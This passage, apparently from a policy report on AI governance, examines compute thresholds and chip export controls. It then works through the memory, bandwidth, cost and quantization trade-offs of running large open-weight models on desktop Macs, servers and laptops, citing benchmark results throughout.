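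Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues more moderately that export controls still impose costs and delays but can no longer determine who leads in AI. It bases this mainly on the spread of Chinese models, which made up 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) also favours keeping the controls but rejects the assumption that chips are a permanent chokepoint.

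### Hooker's case against thresholds

Some laws use compute as a measure of risk, such as the EU's, which sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) calls such thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

Her evidence comes largely from small models that beat large ones. Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon, which had 180 billion. On a public leaderboard, the average score of the best models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 per cent to 77 per cent in two years. This is weaker evidence about training compute than it looks, because a small model trained on much more text can use a surprising amount of compute. It is the right evidence for local use, though, since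 the number of parameters largely determines whether a model fits on someone's machine.

Hooker also points out that a count of training operations can miss later improvements to a model. Developers can let a finished model reason at length, give it tools or connect it to a search system, and she cites an estimate that some such techniques help as much as five to twenty times more training would. Several companies may each add some training to the same model, and nobody has settled who should keep the total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that adapting an existing model typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computing used in its original training.

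Heavy use of computing at inference lets a model below the threshold act like one above it, as *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns, but somebody has to supply that computing. A company with a datacentre can run a model a thousand times on one problem much faster than a person with a desktop computer can.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) points to the opposite problem with fixed thresholds, which is that they may cover too many models for regulators to check. Its median forecast is that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10²⁶. Both problems can occur at once, because spending on the largest models pushes more of them over the threshold every year, while better methods let models below it reach a given capability. Hooker would replace the fixed number with one that adjusts to each year's models, and would combine compute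 with other measures of risk.

Defenders of thresholds accept much of this. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls them one tool among many and recommends that regulators combine them with tests of what a model can do. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that they may be the only workable measure until governments can test models well themselves, and that requiring registration of a large model does little harm if the model turns out to be safe. This is a persuasive case for registration, but a less persuasive one for thresholds as protection against small models that never come near them.

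### What the argument predicts for chip controls

Hooker's criticism concerns laws that set thresholds by counting operations. Such a threshold could fail completely while export controls still denied chips to their targets. The two models in *Meek Models* do have consequences for export controls, and these differ between a state and a private user.

For a state that trains its own models, the training model predicts that each chip denied will matter less as everyone's computing grows. Suppose controls leave a rival with a tenth of the leader's effective computing. The scaling law puts the rival's loss about 0.18 above the leader's when the leader uses 10²² operations, but only about 0.04 above it when the leader uses 10²⁶. The rival's delay in matching the leader stays at about 20 months if efficiency improves fourfold a year. The same equations therefore support both critics of the controls,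 who can point to the shrinking gap in loss, and defenders, who can point to the constant delay.

The inference model predicts that tighter chip controls will have almost no direct effect on private users. Which models they can run depends on what companies have published and how quickly the cost of running those models falls. Controls still affect these users indirectly if they delay the companies that publish models. If no new models were published, users could keep running the best existing one.

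Neither model predicts that controls will fail to limit the number of copies a country can run. *Meek Models* compares the quality of models but leaves out how many copies each side can run, so it doesn't refute Heim's argument about virtual employees. The prediction about private users also depends on the ninefold annual fall in cost. If much of that fall comes from how companies run large datacentres, people with their own machines will catch up more slowly than the equations imply, and memory may limit them well before price does.

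## What a desk machine can run, and how fast

To run a published model, a computer has to hold the weights in memory and read a large part of them again for every token it writes. The amount of memory determines which models will run, and the speed of the memory usually determines how long the user waits. Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model, is a clear example of both limits. Meta released the weights in October 2026 after working with Apple to make the model run on Mac Studio desktops, and Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026) gives its speed there.

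### Fitting the weights into memory

The memory a model needs is:

Memory in bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8 + working memory

Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights. At their original 16 bits (two bytes) each, they take up 1,632 GB, more than three times the 512 GB of memory in the largest Mac Studio. Quantizing them to a 4-bit format reduces this to 493 GB, with some loss of quality. That works out to 4.8 bits per weight, because the format also stores scaling factors for small groups of weights, and some layers probably keep a higher precision.

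Working memory is mostly the key-value cache, the intermediate results that the software keeps for every earlier token in the conversation so that it doesn't have to compute them again. The cache grows with the length of the text. Apple also tested Mistral Medium 3.5, whose 128 billion parameters take up 128 GB at 8 bits each. With 65,536 tokens of text loaded, the model occupied 158 GB.

Muse Spark Open's weights would leave 19 GB free on a 512 GB Mac, too little for this working memory, and the operating system also needs some of that space. By default, macOS lets the graphics processor use only about 75 per cent of the memory, according to Pinggy's *Self-Hosting LLMs on the 512GB M5 Ultra Mac Studio* (2026), though one command raises the limit. Meta's setup guide therefore specifies two 512 GB machines or four with 256 GB.

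### Writing one token at a time

For each new token, the processor must fetch every weight that the model uses for that token. Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes it can fetch per second, therefore sets a ceiling:

Tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

The M5 Ultra, the chip in the largest Mac Studio, reads 1.2 TB of memory a second. If Muse Spark Open used all 493 GB of its weights for every token, it could generate at most about 2.4 tokens a second (1,200 ÷ 493).

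It is much faster than that because it is a mixture of experts (MoE). Each layer contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 384 experts in each of its 40 layers and uses six per layer, so a token passes through 240 of the 15,360. The next token may need different experts, so the user must buy enough memory to hold all the parameters, but the speed depends on the number used per token.

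Muse Spark Open has 42 billion active parameters. At 4.8 bits each, they take up about 25 GB, which the chip has to read for each token, so the ceiling rises to about 47 tokens a second. Mistral Medium 3.5 is less than a sixth of Muse Spark Open's total size, but it is dense, meaning that it uses every weight for every token. The same chip has to read 128 GB per token to run it, so the ceiling is only about 9 tokens a second.

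Apple measured just over 36 tokens a second for Muse Spark Open on four linked Mac Studios with 8,192 tokens of text loaded, which is several times faster than most people read. The ceiling of 47 tokens a second is based on the bandwidth of one machine. If two machines each hold half of the layers, only one works on a given token at any moment, so the ceiling for a single user stays at 47. If four machines each compute a quarter of every layer, they read the weights at the same time and the ceiling rises to almost 190. At 36 tokens a second, each token takes 28 milliseconds, and reading the weights takes only about five of those. The rest goes on arithmetic, the key-value cache, and passing results between machines.

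The speed of a cluster depends heavily on the connection between its machines. Creative Strategies' *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster* reports that a software update letting Macs read one another's memory directly raised the speed of Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from Moonshot AI, from 5 to 25 tokens a second on the same machines.

### Reading the prompt

The speed of arithmetic limits how fast the computer reads the user's prompt. The whole prompt is available from the start, so the computer can load a layer's weights and apply them to a large batch of tokens before moving on. It therefore uses each byte it loads from memory in many calculations.

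Processing an 8,192-token prompt with Muse Spark Open takes about 690 trillion operations (8,192 tokens × 42 billion active parameters × 2). Willison, in *NVIDIA DGX Spark + Apple Mac Studio = 4x Faster LLM Inference*, puts the older M3 Ultra chip at 26 trillion operations a second, so the wait would be at least 26 seconds. Apple claims the M5 Ultra has up to 4.3 times the peak AI computing power, which could cut the wait to about six seconds. In Apple's tests of smaller models, the M5 Ultra produced its first token up to 4.6 times sooner than the M3 Ultra but generated the rest only 1.6 times as fast, close to the 1.5-fold increase in memory bandwidth.

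Willison describes an experiment in which the company EXO Labs combined two machines with different strengths. Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer, does 100 trillion operations a second but reads only 273 GB a second from memory, while a Mac with an M3 Ultra chip reads 819 GB. EXO Labs had the Spark read the prompt and the Mac write the answer, and the pair ran a small model 2.8 times as fast.

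A person chatting with a model usually waits only briefly for it to read the prompt. For an AI agent, reading can take up most of the running time, because agents often resend tens of thousands of tokens at every step. Pinggy cites a benchmark in which GLM-5.2, a 743-billion-parameter model from Z.AI, read 214 tokens a second and wrote 17.7 on an M3 Ultra. At those rates, an agent that reads 60,000 tokens and writes 200 would spend nearly five minutes reading and 11 seconds writing. Software can avoid much of the reading time by saving its results for text it has already read, as long as the beginning of the prompt doesn't change.

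### Ordinary processors

The same calculation applies to a computer without a capable graphics processor. An ordinary CPU performs about a trillion operations a second and fetches about 50 GB a second from memory, according to *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026), so it has to perform 20 operations per byte to stay fully busy. Generating a token takes only two operations per weight, or four per byte with 4-bit weights, so the CPU spends most of its time waiting for data.

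How long the processor waits for data depends on its memory channels. A channel of fast DDR5 memory carries about 51 GB a second. A good desktop PC has two channels, or about 100 GB a second, and a server processor may have twelve, or about 614. Muse Spark Open could run at no more than 4 tokens a second on the desktop, if it fit in the desktop's memory, and 24 on the server. The dense Mistral model could run at no more than 0.8 on the desktop and 4.8 on the server.

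Measured speeds for large models on consumer machines are low. *Capacity over TFLOPS* (2026) tested a 27-billion-parameter model, stored at 4 bits per weight, on clinical text. A desktop processor from 2022 generated 2.36 tokens a second after an 18-second wait, and a laptop processor from 2018 generated 0.62 tokens a second after an 85-second wait. The paper recommends such machines for summarizing documents overnight. A 2-billion-parameter model ran at 19 tokens a second on the desktop, fast enough for conversation.

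Servers do much better. One hobbyist's blog post, *1T MoE Kimi-K2.5 CPU Inference*, describes running a version of Moonshot's model, which has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token, on a single 16-core AMD server processor with 768 GB of memory. The hobbyist used llama.cpp, free software for running models on one's own machine. At 4 bits, the model generated 10 to 13 tokens a second. Processing a 16,000-token prompt took 44 minutes, and with that much text loaded, the model generated only 2.4 tokens a second.

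Chipmakers have sped up prompt reading by adding matrix instructions, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Intel's version, AMX, raises a server processor's peak speed from about 18 trillion operations a second to 144 trillion, compared with 364 trillion for a high-end workstation graphics card, according to *CoX-MoE* (2026). Intel engineers tested AMX on DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters at 8 bits, in LMSYS's *Cost Effective Deployment of DeepSeek R1 with Intel® Xeon® 6 CPU* (2025). On two top-end Xeon processors, with a prompt of about a thousand tokens, the wait for the first token fell from 24.5 seconds with llama.cpp to 1.9 seconds. Writing sped up only two and a half times, from 5.8 to 14.7 tokens a second. The engineers were promoting their employer's product, but the pattern is what the two formulas predict.

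Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested the memory limit more directly in *HiNa-MoE* and found that a server processor takes about as long to run an expert on one token as on sixteen, because it spends most of the time fetching the expert's weights. Their own code reached 96 per cent of the memory speed they had measured on one server, so programmers have little more to gain on that part of the work. In a server with two processors, each processor read its own memory at 234 GB a second but the other's at only 95, so careless placement of the weights wastes much of the bandwidth.

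A consumer graphics card can make a server much faster, even when the model is far too large for the card's memory. KTransformers runs the model's experts on the CPU and the other layers on the card, and generates about 16 tokens a second with DeepSeek-V3 at 4 bits. In *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) calculated that KTransformers was using only half of its server's memory bandwidth. Their own system reached 28 tokens a second on two modest server processors and a consumer card. At the model's original 8-bit precision, it generated 21.5 tokens a second, just above the 20 that cloud services typically aim for. It processes prompts at up to 1,200 tokens a second by streaming the weights through the graphics card.

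The line between ordinary processors and accelerators is also less clear than it was. Yang and colleagues tested a pair of Intel server processors with accelerator-style memory. The pair reached 853 GB a second, but the fast memory held only 128 GB in total, too little for the complete models. Microsoft rents out CPU servers that read up to 7 TB a second, according to *Striking the Right Balance between Compute and Copy* (2025). That would put the ceiling for Muse Spark Open above 270 tokens a second.

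### How close real machines come to the ceiling

The ceiling ignores the key-value cache, communication and the overhead of the software. Pinggy expects real machines to reach 60 to 80 per cent of it. The measurements for large MoE models are lower than that. The ceilings here come from the formula and each machine's rated bandwidth:

| Model | Machine | GB read per token | Ceiling (tokens/s) | Measured (tokens/s) | Source of measurement |
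|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 405B, dense, 4-bit | M3 Ultra Mac | 228 | 3.6 | 2.9 | Pinggy |
| GLM-5.2, MoE, 4-bit | M3 Ultra Mac | 22 | 36 | 17.7 | Pinggy |
| Kimi K2.5, MoE, 4-bit | One 12-channel server CPU | 17 | 35 | 10–13 | *1T MoE Kimi-K2.5 CPU Inference* |
| DeepSeek-R1, MoE, 8-bit | Two 12-channel server CPUs | 37 | 46 | 14.7 | LMSYS |
| Muse Spark Open, MoE, 4-bit | Four M5 Ultra Macs | 25 | 189 | 36 | Apple |

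The dense model reaches at least four-fifths of its ceiling, while the MoE models on a single machine reach a third to a half of theirs. When the weights for a token take only 20 or 30 milliseconds to fetch, the other work takes up a significant share of the time. The processor also has to collect the chosen experts from scattered parts of memory, which is slower than reading straight through.

This effect is strongest for very sparse models. Tom's Hardware's *Exploring Apple Silicon's local AI performance with the Mac Studio* (2026) compared a Mac that reads memory at 546 GB a second with two rivals that read about half as fast. The Mac was only 25 per cent faster on a model with 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active. For strong MoE models, it is therefore more realistic to expect half of the ceiling than 80 per cent.

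### Reading weights from disk

A model that doesn't fit in memory can still run if the computer loads weights from disk as it needs them, but disks are far slower than memory. The fastest consumer drives read about 28 GB a second, which would limit Muse Spark Open to about one token a second.

Li (2026), in *DeepInfer-Mac*, ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has nearly 750 billion parameters, on a MacBook Air with 24 GB of memory. The compressed model takes up about 360 GB of disk. The 8 GB of weights that every token needs stay in memory, along with a small cache of recently used experts, and the laptop reads the other experts from disk after the router has chosen them. The laptop wrote between 0.21 and 0.72 tokens a second. One answer of 69 tokens, about 50 words, took more than six minutes, and reading a prompt of 3,764 tokens took five minutes. Guessing which experts the next layer would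 need and fetching them early sped up writing by 21 per cent. Li compressed the experts to between 2 and 4 bits per weight and did not establish how much ability the model lost.

Other attempts gave similar speeds. *Cacheable by Design?* (2026) reports 0.44 tokens a second for a 235-billion-parameter model that had to read about 12 GB per token. Smaller models adapted to the disk can run much faster. *The Other Half of the Memory Wall* (2026) describes a program trained to predict which experts a 35-billion-parameter model would use, and reports 20 tokens a second with only 3 GB of memory in use.

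At half a token a second, a laptop produces about 43,000 tokens a day, or some 32,000 words, so a patient user could still get a long document out of it. Reasoning models are a worse fit because they may write thousands of tokens before they answer. An answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take between four and thirteen hours on Li's laptop, compared with less than five minutes on the four Mac Studios. An agent that has to read and write hundreds of times in a row would be too slow to be practical at the laptop's speed.

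### Machines, power and prices

Most of the desktop computers people buy for large models use unified memory, because a big pool that the graphics processor can read directly is cheaper than the same amount on graphics cards. The main competitors to Apple's machines are Nvidia's DGX Spark and computers built around AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395 chip, better known as Strix Halo. The last column of the table shows Muse Spark Open's ceiling at each machine's bandwidth, as if the model fitted:

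| Machine | Most memory | Bandwidth | Muse Spark Open's ceiling (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop PC, two memory channels | varies | about 100 GB/s | 4 |
| AMD Strix Halo | 128 GB | 256 GB/s | 10 |
| Nvidia DGX Spark | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 11 |
| Apple Mac Studio, M4 Max (2025) | 128 GB | 546 GB/s | 21 |
| Apple Mac Studio, M5 Max (2026) | 128 GB | 614 GB/s | 24 |
| Apple Mac Studio, M3 Ultra (2025) | 512 GB | 819 GB/s | 32 |
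| Apple Mac Studio, M5 Ultra (2026) | 512 GB | 1,200 GB/s | 47 |

The 128 GB machines suit models of up to roughly 120 billion parameters. Geerling, in *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*, judged that a single M3 Ultra matches four DGX Sparks or four Strix Halo systems. The DGX Spark listed at $3,999, and an M4 Max with the same memory cost about $3,700 when Tom's Hardware first reviewed it. An M5 Ultra costs $5,499 with 96 GB, $9,499 with 256 GB, and at least $22,299 with 512 GB.

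Four of the 256 GB machines, the cheapest Mac setup for Muse Spark Open, cost about $38,000. That is a lot for a household but little for a company, a university department or a well-funded criminal group. A server with eight Nvidia H100s costs $200,000 to $400,000 by Pinggy's estimate, but it can answer many more people at once.

The Macs also use much less electricity than the H100 server. Apple measured a peak of about 300 watts for an M5 Ultra, so four would draw about 1.2 kilowatts, compared with roughly 7 for the server before cooling. That is less than many electric kettles draw, so power use, which Sastry and colleagues counted on to reveal large clusters, would probably not reveal four Mac Studios.

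People who own such machines mostly run smaller models on them. In *M5 Ultra Mac Studio Review*, Viticci (2026) describes moving his personal AI assistants from cloud services to Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, running on a 256 GB Mac. The model responds quickly because only 6 billion of its 125 billion parameters are active, and it leaves most of the memory free. He accepts that cloud models are better and often faster, and that the machine costs as much as several years of the most expensive Anthropic subscription. He switched anyway, partly for privacy.

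### From 2023 to the memory shortage

Local use of language models took off in March 2023, when the programmer Georgi Gerganov ran Meta's LLaMA models on an ordinary CPU and started llama.cpp, as *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) recounts. Two years later, owners of the new M3 Ultra were running the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 on one machine at 17 or 18 tokens a second. By December 2025, four linked M3 Ultras could run the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking at 28 tokens a second, according to AppleInsider's *AI calculations on Mac cluster gets a big boost*. Apple's figure of 36 tokens a second for Muse Spark Open came in October 2026.

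Model design contributed more to this than better hardware did. The memory bandwidth of Apple's best desktop chip rose from 819 GB to 1.2 TB a second between March 2025 and August 2026, or about 30 per cent a year. On the same M3 Ultra, GLM-5.2, an MoE model, runs six times as fast as the dense Llama 405B, although it has almost twice as many parameters. Developers adopted MoE designs largely because they make training and serving cheaper in datacentres, but owners of desktop machines benefited too.

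The largest open models no longer fit on a single desktop machine. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, and takes 1.56 TB in its official 4-bit form. It would need four 512 GB Macs, costing about $89,000 in total. Even the most heavily compressed version needs 610 GB, more memory than any one Mac has.

Then memory became scarce. TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* describes the effect on Apple's buyers. In March 2025 an M3 Ultra with 512 GB cost $9,499. A year later Apple withdrew that option and raised the price of the 256 GB upgrade. By May 2026 it had withdrawn the 256 GB version too, leaving only 96 GB. In June it raised prices on most of its computers. Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, described the market as "a hundred-year flood on the memory pricing". The M5 Ultra arrived in August with up to 256 GB, and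 the 512 GB option returned at the end of October at more than twice the old price. Pandey (2026), in *512GB Mac Studio arrives with a jaw-dropping price*, points out that two 256 GB machines now cost less than one with 512 GB.

The upgrade from 96 GB to 512 GB costs about $37 per gigabyte, up from less than $10 in 2025. Memory costs rose roughly 350 per cent in a year, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited by TechRadar, so Apple was probably passing on much of its own increase. By August, the M4 Max that Tom's Hardware had tested with 128 GB was on sale with no more than 64 GB, and buyers had to wait over two months for it.

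This contradicts the steady decline in hardware costs that Gundlach and colleagues assumed. For buyers who need memory more than computing speed, a dollar spent at Apple bought about a quarter as much memory in late 2026 as it had 19 months earlier. A $9,499 machine now has half the memory, though its bandwidth is higher. For about seven months, nobody could order a new Mac with 512 GB of memory, which limited local use more than any chip control has.

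However, the shortage affects new buyers, not machines already in use. An M3 Ultra bought for $9,499 in 2025 can run GLM-5.2, which Z.AI published later, at nearly 18 tokens a second.

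## What quantization costs in capability

Apple ran Muse Spark Open on four Mac Studios using a copy compressed from 16 bits per weight to about 4. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) notes that the Artificial Analysis index, a common ranking of models, scores copies that companies host at full precision. How well those scores apply to a compressed local copy depends on how much ability the compression removes.

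### Rounding a block of weights

Quantization software divides the weights into small blocks. It stores one scale for each block and a short code for each weight. To recover a weight, the computer multiplies its code by the block's scale. A 4-bit code can take 16 values and a 2-bit code only four.

Take a block of four weights: 0.12, −0.31, 0.07 and 0.70. At 4 bits, let the codes be the whole numbers from −7 to 7, with one of the 16 values unused. The largest code has to reach the largest weight, so the scale is 0.70 ÷ 7 = 0.10. At 2 bits, let the codes be −3, −1, 1 and 3, which makes the scale 0.70 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.23. Each weight takes the nearest code:

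| Original weight | 4-bit code | Recovered at 4 bits | 2-bit code | Recovered at 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.23 |
| −0.31 | −3 | −0.30 | −1 | −0.23 |
| 0.07 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.23 |
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.70 | 3 | 0.70 |

The average error is 0.015 at 4 bits and 0.088 at 2 bits, about six times as large. The largest weight, 0.70, causes much of this error because it sets the scale for its neighbours. Without it, the 4-bit scale would be about 0.044, fine enough to distinguish 0.12 from 0.07. Smaller blocks therefore reduce rounding error, but they require storing more scales.

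### Names on the files

Developers release most large models in BF16, a 16-bit format, or FP8, an 8-bit one. The two common 4-bit formats are NVFP4 and MXFP4. In both, each code represents 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these. *GLM-5.2 NVFP4*, a blog post by Umans, a company that hosts coding models, explains that NVFP4 gives every 16 weights their own 8-bit scale, for a total of about 4.5 bits per weight, while MXFP4 gives every 32 weights a shared scale that must be a power of two. In Nvidia's own worked example, the mean squared error was 0.08 for NVFP4 and 0.72 for MXFP4.

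People who run models at home mostly download GGUF files, the format that llama.cpp reads. Labels such as Q4_K and IQ2_XXS give the approximate number of bits per weight. Formats below 2 bits encode weights in groups. IQ1_S replaces each group of eight weights with an 11-bit index into a fixed list of 2,048 patterns, which takes about 1.6 bits per weight including scales. Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed open models, describes a list of only 256 patterns in its guide *Qwen3.8*, which brings the size down to 1.19 bits per weight.

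A "2-bit" file is rarely 2 bits throughout. In an MoE model, people compress the experts most, because the experts hold most of the weights, and keep the parts that every token passes through at 8 bits. The programmer antirez did this with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 284-billion-parameter model, and reduced it to 81 GB.

### Rounding afterwards, or training for it

Post-training quantization, the method that takes the least compute, rounds the weights of a finished model and at most tunes the scales on a sample of text. In quantization-aware training, the developer applies the rounding while training continues, so the model learns weights that still work when rounded. Google did this for Gemma 3. Unsloth measured the 12-billion-parameter version at 67.07 per cent on MMLU at 4 bits, against 67.15 per cent at 16 bits.

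Developers differ in how much of the training they do with rounded weights. According to Umans, Z.AI rounded GLM-5's weights only while the model learned from example answers, not during the reinforcement learning that followed. Moonshot and DeepSeek rounded weights in both stages.

Some developers release low-precision weights as the official model. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120B in MXFP4, so a laptop and a datacentre run the same 63 GB of weights. Unsloth's *Kimi K3* reports that Moonshot's model uses MXFP4 for its experts and 16 bits for everything else. The 1.56 TB file is therefore the full model, and any smaller file is a reduced copy.

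For such models, even converting to another 4-bit format does some damage. DeepSeek stores 96 per cent of V4-Flash in MXFP4. Unsloth's *DeepSeek-V4* compares a file that keeps those values exactly with one that converts them to the Q4_K grid. The conversion changed almost every weight, with a typical error of about 5 per cent, even though the converted file is larger than the official weights (165 GB against 156 GB).

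### Short tests

A quick way to compare a compressed copy with its original is to give both the same text and count how often they rank the same next token first.

| Model | File | Size (GB) | Average bits per weight | Same first-choice token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | official | 156 | 4.4 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | experts converted to Q4_K | 165 | 4.6 | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | experts at 2 bits | 87 | 2.4 | 78% |
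| Kimi K3 | official | 1,560 | 4.5 | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | Unsloth "2-bit" XL | 861 | 2.5 | 90% |
| Kimi K3 | Unsloth "1-bit" S | 594 | 1.7 | 79% |
| Kimi K3 | smallest | 330 | 0.9 | 74% |

The figures come from different test texts, so they are only roughly comparable. A different token isn't necessarily a mistake, since many sentences can continue in several good ways.

The smallest Kimi K3 file would fit on one 512 GB Mac, but Unsloth's would not. *Kimi K3 GGUF* gives test scores for the smallest file, but its uploader has not yet published the method. At 0.9 bits per weight, the file is smaller than the 1-bit format in its name allows, so the uploader probably dropped or merged some weights as well as rounding them. The copy matched the full model on short programming problems (94.5 per cent on HumanEval) and school mathematics (95 per cent on GSM8K). It scored 92.5 per cent on competition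 mathematics, down from 96, and 79.5 per cent on MMLU, a knowledge test, down from 85. These results are good for a file a fifth of the original size, but the copy makes over a third more errors on MMLU than the full model.

Large models lose almost nothing on short tests when quantized to 4 bits. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 at 8 bits, and a third party converted it to NVFP4, a 4-bit format. The two versions' published scores differ by no more than one point on each of five tests, which cover graduate-level science questions, scientific programming, following instructions, reading long documents and handling customer-service calls. The 4-bit version scored slightly higher on three of them, so the differences are probably noise.

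Small models can lose more capability. *Qwen3-8B-NVFP4* reports that quantization lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score from 91.8 to 86.6 per cent but did not lower its HumanEval score. This conversion also rounded the activations, the intermediate values the model computes as it runs. Home users usually round only the weights, which does less harm.

With long documents, some users compress the key-value cache as well as the weights. *Memory-Constrained Quantization Analysis of Qwen3-Coder-30B* (2026) found that 4-bit weights with an 8-bit cache scored above the 16-bit original on LongBench, a set of long-text questions, and left room for an estimated 225,000 tokens of context. A compressed copy is unlikely to be better than its source, so the higher score probably means that compression caused no measurable loss.

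### Tasks that take hours

Umans doubted the GLM-5.2 scores because none of the five tests involved hundreds of dependent steps. For four days in summer 2026, it let volunteers use the NVFP4 version for their own programming work. The model ran at over 200 tokens a second, and the first users to respond were delighted. Then users reported that its reasoning broke down and that it made more errors than the 8-bit version. One wrote, "my workflow seems dumb with nvfp4 but was good with fp8". Umans then withdrew the model.

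The trial has obvious weaknesses. The volunteers knew which version they were using, Umans had told them of its scepticism in advance, and nobody kept scores. Umans blames the lack of 4-bit training and points to Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code, which had it. When Nvidia converted that model to NVFP4, it scored 74.3 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, against 74.1 before. But this compares one model's benchmark scores with users' impressions of another.

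Kim (2026), in *NariQ*, provides much better evidence, though about a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B. The main test is DeepSWE, a set of 113 software engineering tasks. On average a task takes an agent about 150 tool calls (commands it runs or files it opens) and 50 minutes. The median context is 92,000 tokens. Nvidia's 4-bit version of the model solved at least as many of these tasks as the 16-bit original. Below 4 bits the results depend on who did the compressing:

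| Compressed by | Bits per weight | DeepSWE tasks solved, as % of 16-bit original | Terminal Bench score, as % of 16-bit original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsloth | 4.16 | 90 | 94 |
| Unsloth | 3.80 | 93 | 96 |
| Unsloth | 2.85 | 72 | 90 |
| Unsloth | 2.27 | 32 | 69 |
| IST Austria | 3.00 | 63 | 87 |
| Kim | 3.00 | 107 | 102 |
| Kim | 2.50 | 105 | 96 |
| Kim | 2.00 | 75 | 84 |

Terminal Bench consists of shorter command-line tasks. Short tests can be misleading. The IST Austria file scored 96.9 per cent on AIME, a mathematics competition, against the original's 97.7, but solved only 63 per cent as many DeepSWE tasks as the original.

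Kim's files did better because of what they were tuned on. Compression software commonly tunes files on short pieces of web text and counts every token equally. Kim used transcripts of the original model working as an agent, counted only the tokens the model had written itself, and gave more bits to the parts of the network where rounding did the most damage. An early 2-bit file tuned only on coding transcripts scored 77.3 per cent on AIME. Adding general material raised the score to 86 per cent, still almost 12 points below the original model's.

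The advantage over the other files is large, but it was measured on one 27-billion-parameter model with one attempt per task, and Kim's company, Nari Labs, publishes the files that scored higher. Scores above 100 per cent reflect two or three extra tasks, which is within the noise. Kim's runs also used different agent software from those behind the IST Austria and Unsloth rows, so each row shows a score relative to the original model's in the same setup.

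The largest models seem to tolerate heavier quantization. Unsloth reports that a 1-bit version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the model of nearly 750 billion parameters that Li ran from a laptop's disk, solved 65.8 per cent of DeepSWE. The 284-billion-parameter V4-Flash from July scored 54.4 per cent uncompressed. If the test setups were similar, the newer, larger model did better at 1 bit than the older one did uncompressed. Unsloth also warns against using 1-bit files for agents at all, because they loop, call tools wrongly or return nothing, but it gave that warning alongside compressed versions of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen.

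Evidence from 2025 is less informative. In Unsloth's tests, a 3-bit DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 75.6 per cent on Aider Polyglot, a programming test, and Unsloth announced that it had beaten Claude 4 Opus. That comparison with another company's model doesn't show how much ability the rounding removed. The same tests did show that the rounding method matters, since 1-bit files that rounded every layer equally failed to load or produced gibberish.

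### Why small losses add up

Gundlach and colleagues calculated how differences in per-step accuracy compound between larger and smaller models, and the same calculation applies to a model and its compressed copy. If the original gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and the copy 98.5 per cent, a test of single steps would need thousands of questions to tell them apart. But over 100 steps that must all succeed, the original would finish 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 per cent of tasks and the copy 0.985¹⁰⁰ ≈ 22 per cent.

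The same arithmetic works in reverse for the IST Austria file, which solved 63 per cent as many tasks as the original, at about 150 tool calls each. If every call had to succeed, a 0.3 per cent fall in the success rate per call would be enough to explain the gap (0.997¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64), and no ordinary short test would detect a fall that small.

Real agents tolerate errors better than this model implies, because they can run their code, see that it failed and try again. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) tested four small coding models on competition problems at 16 bits and at 4, with a tool for running programs. The 16-bit version of a 7-billion-parameter model solved 27 problems, 17 without running any code and 10 with the tool. One 4-bit version solved 25, but it needed the tool for all of them.

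Mehboob and colleagues found no statistically significant loss of accuracy in any of the four models, but this is weak evidence that quantization is harmless, because all four solved few problems. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, dropped from 13.9 per cent to about 11 per cent under both rounding methods. That is a loss of about a fifth of its successes, but it was just short of significance because the test was so small.

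Errors also tend to cluster, which makes the loss smaller than the formula predicts. In Unsloth's tests, a compressed Qwen model matched the original on 77 per cent of single tokens and on about 8 per cent of 32-token sequences. If errors were independent, the second figure would be 0.02 per cent. Much of any text is predictable, and the compressed model goes wrong mainly at the few points where several continuations are plausible, which for an agent are often the points where it decides what to do.

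### Do heavily trained models lose more?

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small language models and rounded them afterwards. The more text a model of a given size had learned from, the more the rounding hurt it. Their formula for the added loss is:

Added loss = C · (Dᵃ ÷ Nᵇ) · e^(−P/c)

D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters and P the number of bits per weight after rounding. C, a, b and c are positive constants fitted to the experiments. Because a and b came out similar, the loss depends mostly on D ÷ N, the number of training tokens per parameter. Every bit removed multiplies the loss by the same factor, so going from 4 bits to 3 adds more loss than going from 5 to 4.

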